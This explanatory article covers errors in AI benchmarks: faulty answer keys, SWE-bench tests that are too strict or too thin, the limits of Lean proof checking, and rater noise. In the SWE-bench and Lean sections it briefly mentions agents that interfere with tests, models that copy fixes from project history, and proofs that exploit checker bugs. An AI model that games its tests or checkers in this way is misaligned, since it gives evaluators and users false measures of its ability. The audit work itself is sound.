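A majority vote can find more wrong keys, but it raises more false alarms. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) gave three models 100 pairs of yes/no questions about images on which another model had disagreed with the stored labels. The three models did not see the labels. Their majority vote contradicted 35 of the 37 wrong labels, but it also marked the label wrong in 12 of the 45 cases where the label was right and the other model was wrong.

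False alarms happen because models share mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions lowered this to 26% to 27%. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the key, since two models that both answer a wrongly keyed question correctly also count as sharing a mistake. The researchers therefore treated their 134 unanimous conflicts only as candidates for human review. A software bug had initially hidden most of these conflicts by filling in missing model answers from the key, and fixing it increased the number of conflicts elevenfold.

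Agreement is even weaker evidence when the answers come from a single model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, 100 of 746 unanimous votes were wrong (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous votes were wrong. When given retrieved evidence against its unanimous answer, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. An auditor could use a similar challenge to decide which flags to check first.

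How reliable a flag is therefore depends on how hard the questions are. In the MMLU study, all 12 models agreed on the same wrong answer for at most 6 of the roughly 5,250 questions with correct keys, or about 0.1%. If they had done so for 5% of those questions, there would have been about 260 false alarms alongside the 63 real errors, and only about one flag in five would have been right.

### When expert reviewers miss errors

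A random sample gives an accurate error rate only if the experts recognise the errors in it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. An early check of a sample put the error rate near 1 in 20, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

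Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about once in 3,500 draws. The early reviewers probably passed faulty problems. If they used the same definition of an error, they recognised only about one in eight of the faulty problems (5/42).

Nobody seems to have published an explanation, but one may be that the problems are hard to check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer may follow the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and could easily miss errors that Digital Applied describes as small but critical. By 2026, reviewers could compare the author's solution with ones produced by AI models. The two checks may also have counted errors differently, since the 42% covers every problem that Epoch AI corrected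 or removed, while the early check may have counted only serious errors.

An auditor can measure how many errors reviewers miss by including control items already known to be right or wrong. Guo's annotator labelled images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources, such as sketches, and judged 41% of the labels wrong. Among the control images, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected no correct ones. Dividing 41% by the detection rate of 10/14 gives a corrected estimate of 57%. With so few controls, the confidence interval runs from 40% to 90%.

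The choice of experts also affects the result, because experts disagree. ImageNet has two independent sets of new labels, and they disagree on whether the original label was right for 14% of images. One set implies that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and the other implies 15.7%.

### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Wrong keys limit a model's score just as wrong labels in a calibration set limit a judge's measured accuracy. Let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the questions with correct keys, and m the share of wrong keys that the model's answers happen to match. Then

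score = a(1 − e) + m·e.

A model that always answers correctly has a = 1 and m = 0, so its score is 1 − e, or 95% if 5% of the keys are wrong. To score 98% on such a benchmark, a model must match at least 60% of the wrong keys, even if it answers everything else correctly. Random guessing among four options would match only 25%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* suggests that matching wrong keys may be evidence of memorisation, meaning that the questions and their stored answers were in the model's training data. A model can also match wrong keys without having been trained on the test, if its training data contain the same misconception or come from annotators with the same habits.

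ImageNet provides an example of learned habits. Volkov and colleagues scored models on the 48,114 images that show at least one object from ImageNet's list of classes. The original label was valid for 91.4% of these images, so a model that named only objects actually present could score no higher than that against the original labels. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, came very close to that limit, at 91.33%. Against the new labels it scored 91.38%, so it was still wrong on more than 8% of the images.

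The paper's breakdown implies that EVA-02 matched the original label on at least a third of the images where that label was wrong. The test images were not in its training data, so it had probably learned how the annotators tended to label such images. The score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new labels. The old labels had therefore exaggerated EVA-02's lead, which shrank from 19 points to 14.

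Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and removed 7 others. If all 19 faults made the oracle reject the right answer, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original tier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, according to Digital Applied.

A known ceiling can also lead people to excuse real mistakes. A model that scores 94% under a ceiling of 95% looks nearly perfect, but it could be matching some wrong keys and missing questions whose keys are correct. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* found that label errors were hiding such failures, and proposed smaller, carefully checked "platinum" benchmarks, where nearly every remaining error would be the model's.

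### Whether corrections change the ranking

Wrong keys always make individual scores less accurate, but their effect on rankings varies. The table compares five cases.

| Benchmark | Faulty items | Ranking after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD (text-to-SQL) | 48 of a random 100 | Moves of up to 9 places among 16 systems |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Up to 5% | DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second |
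| FrontierMath | 42% | Broadly the same |
| Four medical benchmarks | At least 125 of 3,076, according to a language model | Order of 12 models unchanged |
| ImageNet-Hard (images from ImageNet) | 32% | Top-ten models moved by up to 2 places |

The formula for the ceiling helps explain the differences. If no model matches the wrong keys, each score is a(1 − e), so every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. FrontierMath is close to this case. Most of its problems are unpublished and have no answer options, so a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong key. Both Digital Applied and backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on a news aggregator, report that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

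Wrong answer keys can change how models rank when some models match those keys more often than others, or when the models' scores are close. The Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* page reports the GSM8K result. Strong models score near the maximum on GSM8K's simple problems, so a few wrong keys can determine their ranking.

In the text-to-SQL study, Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source systems on 100 random examples from BIRD before and after correcting 48 of them. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from 7th place to a tie for 1st. GSR fell from 4th to 13th although its score rose slightly, because other systems gained more. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100 examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the choice of examples does not explain the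 change.

Some of CHESS's gain clearly came from false rejects. On 12 examples, the researchers changed only the stored query, and CHESS's verdict went from wrong to right. In 11 of them, CHESS's original query matched the corrected stored query. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit on two examples because it had made the same mistake as the annotators, counting duplicates that it should have ignored.

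But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the key. The researchers also reworded 19 questions and corrected the background information for 17, so the systems received partly different tasks the second time. SFT CodeS-15B lost ten more examples where the question or background information had changed. With 100 examples, each one is worth a percentage point, so systems with similar scores can easily swap places.

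How an auditor corrects the key also affects the scores. On ImageNet-Hard, Guo first added the correct labels but kept the old ones, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. This method still rewards a model for matching a wrong label. When Guo accepted only the correct labels and left out images without any, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes.

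Removing faulty questions changes what the score measures. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an audit in which researchers at Yale University and elsewhere examined 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. Only 12 contained a physics error. On one benchmark, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94.4%, but the two scores are not comparable because the new one covers only the 54 problems that the researchers kept and gives the model four attempts at each.

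The medical result is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it appears. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 questions and found 107 that every model got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. In a review that no clinician checked, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, judged the keys to 65 of the 107 questions wrong, outdated or ambiguous, along with 60 of the 445 keys to questions on which the four leading models disagreed. An audit limited to questions that every model got wrong would therefore have missed nearly half of the suspect keys.

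Removing all 125 suspect questions did not change the order of the models, but only 60 of those questions could have affected it. Every model had scored zero on the other 65, so removing them raised all scores by the same factor. Correcting the answer key instead of removing the questions could still have changed the order, because models would have gained credit for correct answers that the key had marked wrong.

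## Checking test suites and proof checkers

A test suite is a set of executable tests that doesn't need an answer key. Someone still has to decide what counts as passing each test, and that decision can be wrong or incomplete. The most closely studied test suites are those in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI agents fix problems in real software.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. A user reports a problem, called an issue, and a developer submits a fix, usually with new tests. The benchmark gives an agent the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The agent then writes its own patch, a set of code changes, without seeing the tests.

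OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests decide whether the patch passes. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the patch has solved the problem. The second set consists of regression tests, which pass both before and after the developer's fix and show whether the patch has broken something else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets, so one overly strict test is enough to cause a false reject, while a false accept happens only if all the tests miss the fault.

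The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro also takes tasks from project histories, but its tasks are harder and cover four programming languages. Its public part has 731 tasks.

Developers write such tests to check one particular fix, so they have no reason to consider other solutions or the mistakes another programmer might make.

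### Tests that are too strict or too thin

One task in SWE-bench Verified, sympy-18199, comes from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. The function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers a, n and p, and looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0 is a root when a = 289 (17 × 17), n = 5 and p = 17, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. An agent can solve the task by adding 0 to the results when a is a multiple of p.

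The developer's fix addressed three issues. According to its summary, the function now also supports composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). With p = 15, for example, x² = 1 has the roots 1, 4, 11 and 14. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

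Tests can also depend on a developer's arbitrary choice. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test file imports a function named `get_annotation`. The developer made up this name, and the task description doesn't mention it. Many valid patches have no function with that name, so they fail with an import error.

In other tasks, the tests cover too few cases. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in two lists, x and y. The original test uses data with missing values in both. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passes when each list has one missing value, because the lengths still match, but it fails when only x has one.

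It can be hard to tell whether a missing test would be fair. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The reference patch (the developer's own fix) converts the password to a string first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The researchers count these as wrong because the other program accepts only strings. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a test that includes them is arguably too strict.

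### Four checks, starting with the cheapest

A designer can first run the tests on the original code, where the tests for the issue should fail, and then on the code with the reference patch, where they should pass. Some tests give different results from run to run, so one run isn't enough. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents write tests, runs each test suite three times on the reference program and drops any test whose result changes.

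This run should also confirm that the scoring program records every test result. SWE-bench's scoring program reads results from a text log, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that it often misread the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. Their corrections changed the stored lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed.

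The second check is to run valid solutions that work differently from the reference patch. The reference patch can't reveal a test that is too strict, because the developer wrote the test to fit it. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore runs test suites on patches from a range of coding agents and measures how reliably the tests accept correct patches and how reliably they reject incorrect ones. Two earlier benchmarks only required tests to fail on the original code and pass on the reference patch.

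Confirming that alternative patches are correct takes expert time, but a designer can also look for overly strict tests by comparing the tests with the task description. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two LLM judges rate how far the tests went beyond the description. On 206 tasks already labeled through human audits or agents' results, the judges flagged 89% of those whose tests human auditors had found too strict and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. Relaxing the tests on flagged tasks let 61% of 2,186 failed patches pass. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since relaxed tests can miss faults.

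Coverage, the third check, measures which lines of code the tests run. A mistake in a line that no test runs can't make a test fail. Running more of the project's existing tests is often the easiest way to increase coverage, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed in the fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the test files on patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of each agent's patches failed a test that the reference patch passed, not counting failures over coding conventions such as trailing spaces. The agents' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the failing patches made Django encode session data in a format that its existing decoding function couldn't read.

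Tests with high coverage can still miss a mistake. In the Django password task, the original test runs the line that lacks the string conversion, but the test's password, "secret", doesn't trigger the fault.

The fourth check is mutation testing, which measures how many deliberately altered versions of the code, called mutants, the tests reject. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and its code checks whether `total >= 50`. The code passes tests with totals of $30 and $80. So does a mutant that checks `total > 50`, although it is wrong for an order of exactly $50, so the suite needs a test with that amount. A mutant that checks `not total < 50` passes too, but it behaves like the original code. Someone therefore has to examine the mutants that pass before counting them as gaps in the tests.

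The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests reject. *TestSuiteBench* first removes any test that fails on the reference program, because a test that rejects everything would give a perfect mutation score. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) made 1,962 mutants of code that agents had patched in 271 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of them and passed the other 450 or so. If all the mutants are faulty, the mutation score is the tests' specificity on the mutants. Their specificity on real patches may differ, because agents make different kinds of mistakes from those in the mutants.

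### Adding tests to SWE-bench Verified

Yu, Zhu and colleagues built UTBoost, which uses GPT-4o to write missing tests. The model reads the issue, the existing tests and a list of the project's files, then picks the file where a new test belongs, then the function, and finally a few lines. It writes dozens of candidate tests for each task. If the reference patch and an agent's patch give different results on a new test, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were insufficient.

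This process found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with missing tests, all of which had passed the 2024 review. The new tests rejected 92 patches that had passed. The log-reading fix exposed others, bringing the total to 169 wrongly passed patches. Correcting these results changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard (24.4%). The first-placed agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the second from 54.2% to 53.6%, so they tied for first.

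SWE-ABS makes a more thorough search, using GPT-5 and mutants:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests.
2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general.
3. A program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.
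4. GPT-5 writes mutants of the reference patch that pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault.
5. Three language-model verdicts, combined by majority vote, decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
6. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, GPT-5 relaxes the test. If a faulty mutant passes them all, GPT-5 writes a new test that rejects it.

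Yu, Cao and colleagues applied both systems to 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests.

| Added tests | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Patches rejected | Average fall in score | Rank correlation with the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points | 0.86 |
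| SWE-ABS, final version | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.78%) | 14.56 points | 0.82 |

The top agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it fell to fifth place. UTBoost's small numbers show that a search can find only a few of the faulty patches that exist. The first set of generated tests led to a newly rejected patch in 190 tasks. The coverage step raised that number to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

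For the 53 tasks in the second row, the researchers found that their own new tests were too strict. They corrected these tests for the final version, but these tasks still account for 501 of its 2,184 rejections. The result therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgment about which differences from the reference patch are mistakes.

Wang, Pradel and Liu were more cautious about such differences. They had a language model write tests to find where agents' patches and the reference patches behave differently, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patches. In a sample of 77 of these, they judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The two studies covered different agents, but part of the gap between 11% and 19.78% may come from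 how each team treated unclear cases.

UTBoost and SWE-ABS also re-examined only patches that had passed, so their new tests could lower a score but never raise it. The top agent's 62.20% is therefore not an estimate of its true success rate, because some of its failed patches may have been correct. Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests only for failed patches, so scores could only rise. A designer who wants a fair score has to test passed patches more strictly and also check whether failed patches were wrongly rejected.

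Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-ABS lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. But the two results aren't quite comparable, because SWE-ABS used only Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, which excluded tasks where no score could fall.

A project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes even a thorough test suite, and some agents interfere with the tests instead of solving the task.

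### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy example. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

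As with answer keys, faults are more common in a sample of failures than in the full benchmark, so the 59.4% is not an overall error rate. The sample had 82 faulty tasks, which means at least 16.4% of all 500 are faulty. Thin tests make tasks easier to pass, so the sample was also a poor place to look for them.

When tests are too strict, models sometimes pass them because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

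OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

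Much of the difference between the reviews concerned thin tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the filter may have missed faults. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro for strict tests alone, which suggests that the filter did miss some, unless the judges applied a lower threshold. Without unflagged tasks as controls, the engineers' false alarm rate is also unknown.

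A model can still pass a "broken" task. The best model had passed about 587 tasks, or 80.3% of the benchmark. Removing the 200 tasks from the agents' review leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks removed. Removing the engineers' 249 leaves 482, so it must have passed at least 105 of those. Thin tests explain some of these passes, and others may be lucky guesses or answers the model found elsewhere. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's history.

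### What a proof checker certifies

A test suite tries a program on a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof checker examines every step of a proof down to the foundations of mathematics (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small part of the software called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the proof uses.

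This guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can read it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times. Within a day, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and confirmed the proof.

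Someone still has to run the checker correctly. Lean lets users skip a step with the command `sorry` or add new axioms, including false ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | Problems it catches |
|---|---|
| Build the project without errors or warnings | Invalid steps and gaps in the theorem's own proof |
| List the axioms that the proof uses | Gaps in earlier results and extra assumptions |
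| Replay the stored proof with the tool lean4checker | Code that adds theorems without the kernel's approval |
| Compare the proof with a separately written statement, using the tool comparator | Code that secretly changes the statement's meaning or tampers with the computer |

The manual recommends the last check only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. But it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, which is a good reason to use comparator in a benchmark that scores such proofs.

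Even the first check can be difficult for a very large proof. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked the Xena blogger, who writes about Lean for mathematicians, to look at the code. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the build succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July 2026, that allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted, even a false one, and even through comparator. The kernel has several independent versions, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. Nanoda, a separate checker, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Cross-checking therefore protects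 well against accidental errors, but less well against someone who looks for a bug in each checker.

### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

A correct proof of the wrong statement passes all of these checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for the natural numbers includes zero, so a formal statement that uses it without excluding zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition of this statement because it is well-formed.

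If a statement is false by mistake, nobody can prove it, so the error is visible on a benchmark because every attempt at the problem would fail, as with a test that is too strict. A statement that is too weak causes false accepts. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem requires n to be at least 3 and, by mistake, also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean accepts a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

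Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. In such cases, "checked in Lean" is no evidence for the paper's main result. Lean made no error in these cases, and the papers may still be correct.

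A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but not the paper's argument for it.

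The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says that a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. This is easier for well-known problems, because the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main library, have already checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For other results, the statement may rely on many new definitions. For example, a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

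The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The proof is itself evidence that the definitions are right, because if a mistake had removed a real group from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group appears on the list, an extra group added by mistake would not stop the proof.

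When a benchmark's designer writes the formal statements, an expert needs to check each one only once, and Lean can then score any number of attempts. But someone has to read every new statement if a model writes both the statement and the proof. Trying small values first can save time. In the Fermat example, setting a, b and c to zero would have exposed the mistake.

Some mathematical answers don't need a formal proof, because a program can check them directly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, each with its own checking program. The simplest programs substitute numbers into an equation. Epoch AI chose this approach over Lean partly because some of the problems are hard to express in Lean and it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at writing formal proofs.

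Unsolved problems have no reference solutions, so Epoch AI tests each checking program on variants with known solutions. Some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a model that can factor certain very large numbers quickly has almost certainly found a new method, even though the result doesn't prove that the method always works. Epoch AI adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

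## Measuring the noise in human ratings

No program can determine whether an essay is persuasive or whether a software project would want a patch, so evaluators usually ask people. Researchers also test LLM judges against human ratings, so errors in the ratings distort the judges' measured accuracy.

Raters disagree even with detailed instructions. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers scored model responses from 1 to 5, using a rubric and a reference answer worth 5 points. Two people independently scored each response and gave the same score only 52.2% of the time. Their scores differed by more than two points in 17.1% of cases. Experts disagree too. The two reviews in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro produced different counts of broken tasks.

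Raters sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake, such as misreading a response. They may also apply different standards, so one gives a 3 where a stricter rater gives a 2. And some items have more than one defensible rating. For example, if the instructions for rating customer-service replies don't mention tone, raters could reasonably call an accurate but curt reply either helpful or unhelpful.

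Raters' careless mistakes average out with more ratings per item, as long as the mistakes are independent. When raters apply different standards, the average approaches the standard of the whole pool, which may be stricter or more lenient than the designer intended. On an ambiguous item, more ratings show more precisely how opinion divides, but they can't produce a single right answer.

### How many ratings to collect

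The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items. The correlation between two raters estimates the reliability r of one rater's scores. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, applies this rule, the Spearman–Brown formula, to an earlier collection of drawings. Two raters' creativity scores correlated at only 0.39. With eight ratings per drawing, the reliability is 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 0.84. Five ratings would be enough to reach 0.75. For the benchmark's own drawings, the researchers estimated the correlation between raters from a pilot with 30 drawings and planned for the low end of the estimate, so they collected 12 ratings per drawing.

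With a fixed budget, evaluators must choose between collecting more ratings per item and rating more items, and the research gives conflicting advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends rating more items to get a stable ranking of systems. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

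The best number of ratings per item seems to depend on the material and the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared two simulated models by drawing repeatedly from real human ratings. One model behaved just like the human raters, and the other did so except in a random 30% of its responses. For social-media comments, one rating per comment was enough to separate the models by majority verdict, but comparing the full spread of ratings took 4 to 40. For 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, the cheapest designs used 40 or 100 ratings per conversation, rather than the usual three to five, on every measure that gave a significant result.

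The same person usually rates many items, which reduces the amount of independent information. If a strict rater scores 20 comments, all 20 scores are too low. In the simulation with safety ratings, when Pandita and colleagues kept track of who rated what, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.045 for the difference in accuracy between the models. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) Ignoring the raters' identities lowered the p-value to 0.019, which overstates the evidence. Raters had scored the comments in batches of 20, and accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

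### Adding items with a known verdict

To find out whether a whole pool of raters is too strict, the designer needs some items whose correct verdict is already known, because averaging the ratings won't reveal a bias the raters share. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) suggests testing raters on such items to find unqualified ones, and using simple attention checks to find careless ones. The designer can also mix known items into the study itself, like the control items in an audit of an answer key.

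In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush studied, for the AI evaluation research organisation METR, how many AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified are good enough to merge into a project's official code. They recruited four maintainers, who decide what gets merged, from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, mixed with 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

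The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches (32 of 47). They rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable version, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests. Before the adjustment, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The adjustment reduced this gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply average scores of about 58% from the tests and 23% from the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

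The division assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, but the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. That would raise the baseline and make the adjusted AI scores too low. Some of the 15 rejections may also reflect a real difference in standards between these maintainers and whoever originally merged the patches.

The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch, which can't be checked with a baseline of good patches. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing by 0.68 implies that 58% of those patches were good, but if maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the share is only about 51%. METR could have estimated this error too by adding patches with known faults.

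METR's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and that uncertainty alone could put the gap anywhere from 15 to 29 points. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch in the main comparison. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 points for pytest, but pytest had a single maintainer, so it is hard to tell whether that person was unusually strict or the patches were worse.

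The researchers list other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, the sample covers only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Its evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when only models that were the best at their release are included.

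### Estimating each rater's errors without known answers

Many tasks have no set of items with known verdicts, but repeated ratings can still help separate rater error from item difficulty. If one person often disagrees on items where everyone else agrees, the error is probably theirs. If raters with good records split on an item, the item is probably hard or ambiguous. Asking people to rate some items twice helps distinguish occasional mistakes, which rarely recur, from consistent strictness.

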